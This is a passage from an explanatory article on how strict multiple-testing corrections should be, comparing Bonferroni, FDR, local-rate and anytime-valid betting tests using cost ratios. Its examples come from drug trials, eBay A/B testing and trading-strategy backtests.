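The hurdle is 2.0 when the loss equals the gain, and 3.1 when the loss is nine times the gain. If the researcher knew in advance which direction each real signal would point, these hurdles would fall to 1.7 and 2.8. The formula can also be solved for the ratio of loss to gain that would justify each of the usual hurdles.

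| Rule | Hurdle | Chance that a signal at the hurdle is null | Loss ÷ gain that justifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.96 | 54% | 0.9 |
| Storey, 10% | 2.75 | 19% | 4 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg, 5% | 3.28 | 8% | 12 |
| Bonferroni, 5% | 4.56 | 0.6% | 155 |
| Benjamini-Yekutieli, 1% | 5.32 | 0.1% | 700 |

Of these rules, no correction gives the best total when the ratio is below about 1.6, Storey when it is between about 1.6 and 6, and Benjamini-Hochberg when it is between about 6 and 23. Above that, Bonferroni gives a better total than Benjamini-Hochberg, but it is stricter than necessary until the ratio reaches 155.

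The number of signals tested does not appear in the formula. Bogdan, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2011), in *Asymptotic Bayes-optimality under sparsity of some multiple testing procedures*, derive a similar hurdle for real signals of varying strength. It depends on the loss from a false positive relative to the loss from a missed signal, multiplied by the odds that a signal is null. Making real signals ten times rarer therefore has the same effect as making false positives ten times worse relative to missed signals. The size of the search matters only if it changes those odds. If every added candidate is null, the hurdle should rise much as Bonferroni's does.

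Xiang and colleagues define the local rate as the proportion of the pool's signals at a given t-statistic that are null. The rate therefore depends on which signals are in the pool, as a shrunken estimate does. Because it is a frequency across signals, it avoids some statisticians' objection that a single signal is either null or real, so it makes no sense to give it a probability of being null.

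### The last discovery on the list

A list of signals can have a low share of false discoveries overall while its weakest signals have a high chance of being false. Soloff and colleagues found that in some of Benjamini and Hochberg's original simulations, the last signal to pass was null more than 30% of the time, even though the procedure kept the FDR at 5%.

An FDR limit is also a poor way to express a cost ratio. In the pool above, Benjamini-Hochberg at 5% accepts about 24 real signals for every null one. If a false discovery costs 24 times what a real one gains, the losses cancel the gains. A researcher with those costs needs a stricter limit than 5%, but how much stricter depends on how strong the real signals are.

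Their alternative looks at how closely the p-values are packed. The p-values of 10,000 null signals would lie about 0.0001 apart on average. Where real signals are common, the small p-values are much closer together. The procedure sorts the p-values and accepts the first *k* signals, choosing *k* to make

*k*th p-value − *ℓ* × *k*/*N*

as small as possible. With *ℓ* at 10%, this amounts to accepting more signals as long as the next stretch of p-values is at least ten times as dense as null signals alone would make it. If the signals are independent, the chance that the last one accepted is null is *ℓ* times the null share. The researcher doesn't need to know how strong the real signals are. But the cutoff in any one data set is noisy, and the noise shrinks only with the cube root of the number of signals, so cutting it by a factor of ten takes 1,000 times as many.

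Local rates can also use information that p-values discard. In the simulation by Basu and colleagues, 80% of signals were null and the real ones all had an expected t-statistic of −2. A signal with a t-statistic of −3 is then about 93% likely to be real and one at +3 is almost certainly null, even though both have the same two-sided p-value. Basu and colleagues prove that ranking by the local rate finds the most real signals for a given limit on the chance of a bad list, at least when the signals are independent.

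### When errors are expensive or real signals rare

A strict hurdle makes the most sense when real signals are very rare. When accepting a false signal is as bad as missing a real one, the Bonferroni hurdle of 4.56 would be right for this kind of search if about one signal in 620 were real. A pool of 10,000 would then contain about 16 real signals, each with only a 0.5% chance of passing, so most searches would find none of them. Even with the right hurdle, the researcher would mainly need more data.

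A strict correction also makes sense when an error is hard to undo. Doctors may keep prescribing an approved drug for decades, and a company that builds a factory around a false finding can't get the money back. Still, even an ordinary test is justified only if acting on a false finding is much worse than missing a real one. *A model of multiple hypothesis testing* (Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus, 2026) cites a calculation by the economist Aleksey Tetenov for someone who wants to minimise the maximum regret from a decision. To justify testing a single treatment at the 5% level, that person would have to weight the regret from adopting a bad treatment 102 times as heavily as the regret from missing a good one, and 970 times as heavily at the 1% level.

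Someone who adopts a single signal has more reason to be strict than someone who holds many. If an investor spreads money evenly over 100 signals that each have a 13% chance of being null, about 87 of them should be real, and the portfolio should earn about 87% of what it would if all 100 were real. An investor who puts everything into one of those signals has the same expected return but a 13% chance of earning nothing. If earning nothing would be a disaster, the loss in the formula should be much larger than the money itself.

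A stricter hurdle doesn't change how the signals rank, so it only helps this investor decide whether to adopt the top one. Among 10,000 null signals, the best can easily reach a t-statistic of 4 by luck, but an investor who requires 4.56 would usually reject it.

Strict control also suits claims that other people will rely on. Readers who can't see the failed tests can't calculate the local false discovery rate, and they may build on one finding from a list without checking the rest. Bonferroni's guarantee covers whichever finding they choose. A researcher can still use a lenient hurdle to explore and a strict one for the final claim, much as geneticists do.

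### Cheap follow-ups and small bets

If a researcher can retest each candidate cheaply, a false discovery costs only as much as the second test. Suppose that test costs $1,000 and is always correct, and a real signal earns $10,000. Testing a real signal then gains $9,000, and testing a false one loses $1,000, so in the pool of 10,000 signals, every signal with a t-statistic more than about 0.9 from zero is worth testing. The researcher would run about 4,500 follow-up tests and find about 1,700 of the 2,000 real signals.

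Website experiments are an extreme case of small bets. *A Decision Theoretic Approach to A/B Testing* (2017) studies eBay, which tests changes by showing them to some users and not others. The best threshold for a single test was a one-tailed p-value of 0.45, so eBay should adopt almost any change that did better than the old version. *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (2024) arrives at 0.5 when the average change has no effect. The thresholds are this lenient because a change that looks slightly better is more likely to help than to harm, and choosing the worse of two nearly equal versions does little harm. But eBay sometimes modifies a change and tests it again, which gives it more chances to pass by luck. After a Bonferroni correction for these retests, a threshold of 0.05 would be strict enough for 99% of eBay's features.

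For an investor with many small positions, the loss from a null strategy is mostly the cost of trading it. Suppose each real strategy earns 3.6% a year before costs. If trading costs 1% a year, a real strategy gains 2.6% and a null one loses 1%, so the best hurdle is about 1.6. If trading costs 3%, the gain is only 0.6% and the best hurdle rises to about 2.8. The Bonferroni hurdle would be right only if trading cost about 3.58% a year, leaving a gain of about 0.02%.

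These figures assume the investor knows the costs and the share of signals that are real, but investors seldom do. *Error Costs When Testing at Multiple Alpha Levels* (2024) warns that "optimal" thresholds are very sensitive to both. If only 5% of the pool were real instead of 20%, the hurdle for a nine-to-one cost ratio would be 3.9 instead of 3.1. The paper suggests that reporting results at several standard thresholds may lead to lower costs on average than optimising with a bad model.

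### When research costs justify an adjustment

Viviano and colleagues base a different argument for correction on the incentives of whoever runs the tests. In their model, a regulator sets the hurdle for approval, and a company then decides whether to pay for a study. The company profits from each approval whether or not the treatment works, so the regulator wants a hurdle that makes it unprofitable to test useless treatments.

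Suppose an approval is worth $100 million to the company and a trial costs $5 million. If the drug is useless and the regulator tests at the 5% level, the company can expect $5 million from a false approval, which only just covers the trial. If it can also test the drug in ten groups of patients at no extra cost, its expected income from false approvals rises to $50 million. The regulator can remove this profit by testing each group at 0.5%, which is the Bonferroni correction. But if each group needs its own $5 million trial, the total cost is also $50 million and the regulator can keep testing at 5%. In general,

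significance level for each test = cost of the study ÷ (reward per discovery × number of tests)

Real costs fall between these two cases. Viviano and colleagues use an estimate that 46% of the cost of an average late-stage drug trial is fixed. The table shows the resulting significance levels if 5% is right for a single test.

| Number of tests | Cost-based level | Bonferroni level |
|---|---|---|
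| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 3.2% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 1.7% |
| 9 | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| No limit | 1.4% | 0% |

By the same logic, larger trials should have a looser significance threshold, because a company is less likely to run an expensive trial of a useless drug. If 2.5% is the right threshold for a single test, the threshold for each of two tests would be 1.2% in trials of half the usual size and 2.3% in trials of double the size.

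Viviano and colleagues also studied funding proposals to the Abdul Latif Jameel Poverty Action Lab, which supports experiments on anti-poverty programmes. Doubling the number of treatments raised a project's cost by only about 9% to 16%, so the right adjustment was almost as strict as Bonferroni.

Testing another stock-market signal on a computer costs almost nothing, so under the model, the right correction for data mining would be very close to Bonferroni. This is a good argument when the person searching is paid for discoveries that don't work, such as a fund company that can sell a product with a lucky backtest. It doesn't apply to investors who trade their own money, because a false discovery earns them nothing. The model also assumes that the regulator plans for the worst case, in which every treatment is harmful, and that the company commits to its tests before seeing any data.

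### Searches with no fixed list

The Bonferroni correction requires knowing the number of tests, but many searches don't have a fixed list of tests. A researcher tries one signal, sees that it almost works, and uses that result to design the next one. Nikolopoulos notes that in machine learning the number of trials is often hidden inside the search or effectively infinite.

One solution is to record every trial. *What survives honest evaluation?* (Gençay, 2026) describes a system in which large language models search for trading strategies while software counts each one they evaluate. The software then compares the best result with what luck would produce in that many trials. The system rejected every strategy that two leading models found in searches of up to 100 candidates. Some of those strategies may still have been worth something. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5 needs 36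 years of data for an expected t-statistic of 3, so a strict test of a shorter record will usually reject it. Counting trials also can't catch a strategy that uses future information. Gençay deliberately built one with a Sharpe ratio of 35, and it passed the statistical checks.

A researcher can also hold back some data and test only the finished strategy on it. This works once, but if many strategies are tested on the same held-back data, some will pass by luck, and using each result to design the next strategy can make the problem worse. In 2015, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a way to reuse such data safely. Software compares a strategy's results on the original and held-back data and, if they roughly agree, reports only the original result. If they disagree, it reports the held-back result with random noise added, and after a set number of disagreements the researcher needs new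 data. The noise keeps the researcher from learning the quirks of the held-back data, but it also hides small effects, and the original theory assumes independent observations.

Online FDR control tests hypotheses as they arrive, one at a time. In alpha-investing, which Dean Foster and Robert Stine introduced in 2008, a researcher starts with a small budget of allowed error and uses part of it on each test. Each discovery adds to the budget, so a productive search can continue indefinitely, while a long run of failures leaves very little for later tests. The standard guarantees require each p-value to be valid given the earlier results. This assumption is reasonable if each test uses new data, but not if a researcher keeps designing strategies around the same stock-market history.

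Benhamou, Ohana and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Stop the Backtest Yet?*, avoid this problem by counting only returns that arrive after the researcher has fixed a strategy's rules. Their test is "anytime-valid", which means that the researcher can check it every day and stop whenever they like. It works like a series of bets:

1. Start each strategy with one unit of imaginary money. Every day, bet a fraction of it that the strategy will make money after costs.
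2. If the strategy has no edge, the money can't grow on average. The chance that it ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%, however long the betting continues.
3. To allow for many strategies, give each one a share of the 5% error budget when it enters. A strategy with 1/24 of the budget must reach 480 units (24 × 20).
4. Never let the shares add up to more than the whole budget. Abandoning a strategy doesn't return its share, and a modified version needs a new one.

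A researcher who doesn't know how many strategies they will test can still use what is essentially a Bonferroni correction, by dividing a 5% error allowance among the tests, unevenly if they like. The total chance of ever approving a useless strategy is then at most 5%, even if earlier results inspired the later candidates.

Benhamou and colleagues checked this with 3,000 simulated searches in which an agent kept picking whichever useless strategy had recently done best. Repeated tests at the conventional 5% level approved at least one useless strategy in 93% of searches. Requiring 20 units from each strategy, without dividing the budget, reduced this to 18%, and dividing the budget reduced it to 1.8%.

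A strict correction severely reduces statistical power. In another simulation, one of 24 trading rules had a real edge and was followed for 2,868 trading days, or about 11 years.

| Edge per year, before costs | Chance of approval | Median time to approval |
|---|---|---|
| 4.8% | 0% | |
| 9.6% | 8% | 10 years |
| 14.4% | 70% | 9 years |
| 19.2% | 99% | 7 years |
| 28.8% | 100% | 4 years |

On real data from 2015 to 2026, the method approved none of the 24 rules. It probably missed little, since only two made money after costs, and both earned less than 0.1% a year. Repeated conventional tests approved a January trading rule that lost 0.9% a year over the full period.

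Benhamou and colleagues chose to control the chance of any false approval because a single bad launch can be costly, and suggest that people looking for promising ideas may prefer a version that controls the FDR. They also warn that approval doesn't show that a strategy still works. The imaginary money accumulates over the whole record, so early profits can get a strategy approved after its edge has gone. Requiring strategies to qualify again on new returns would help, but each new test uses up more of the error budget and takes more years of data.
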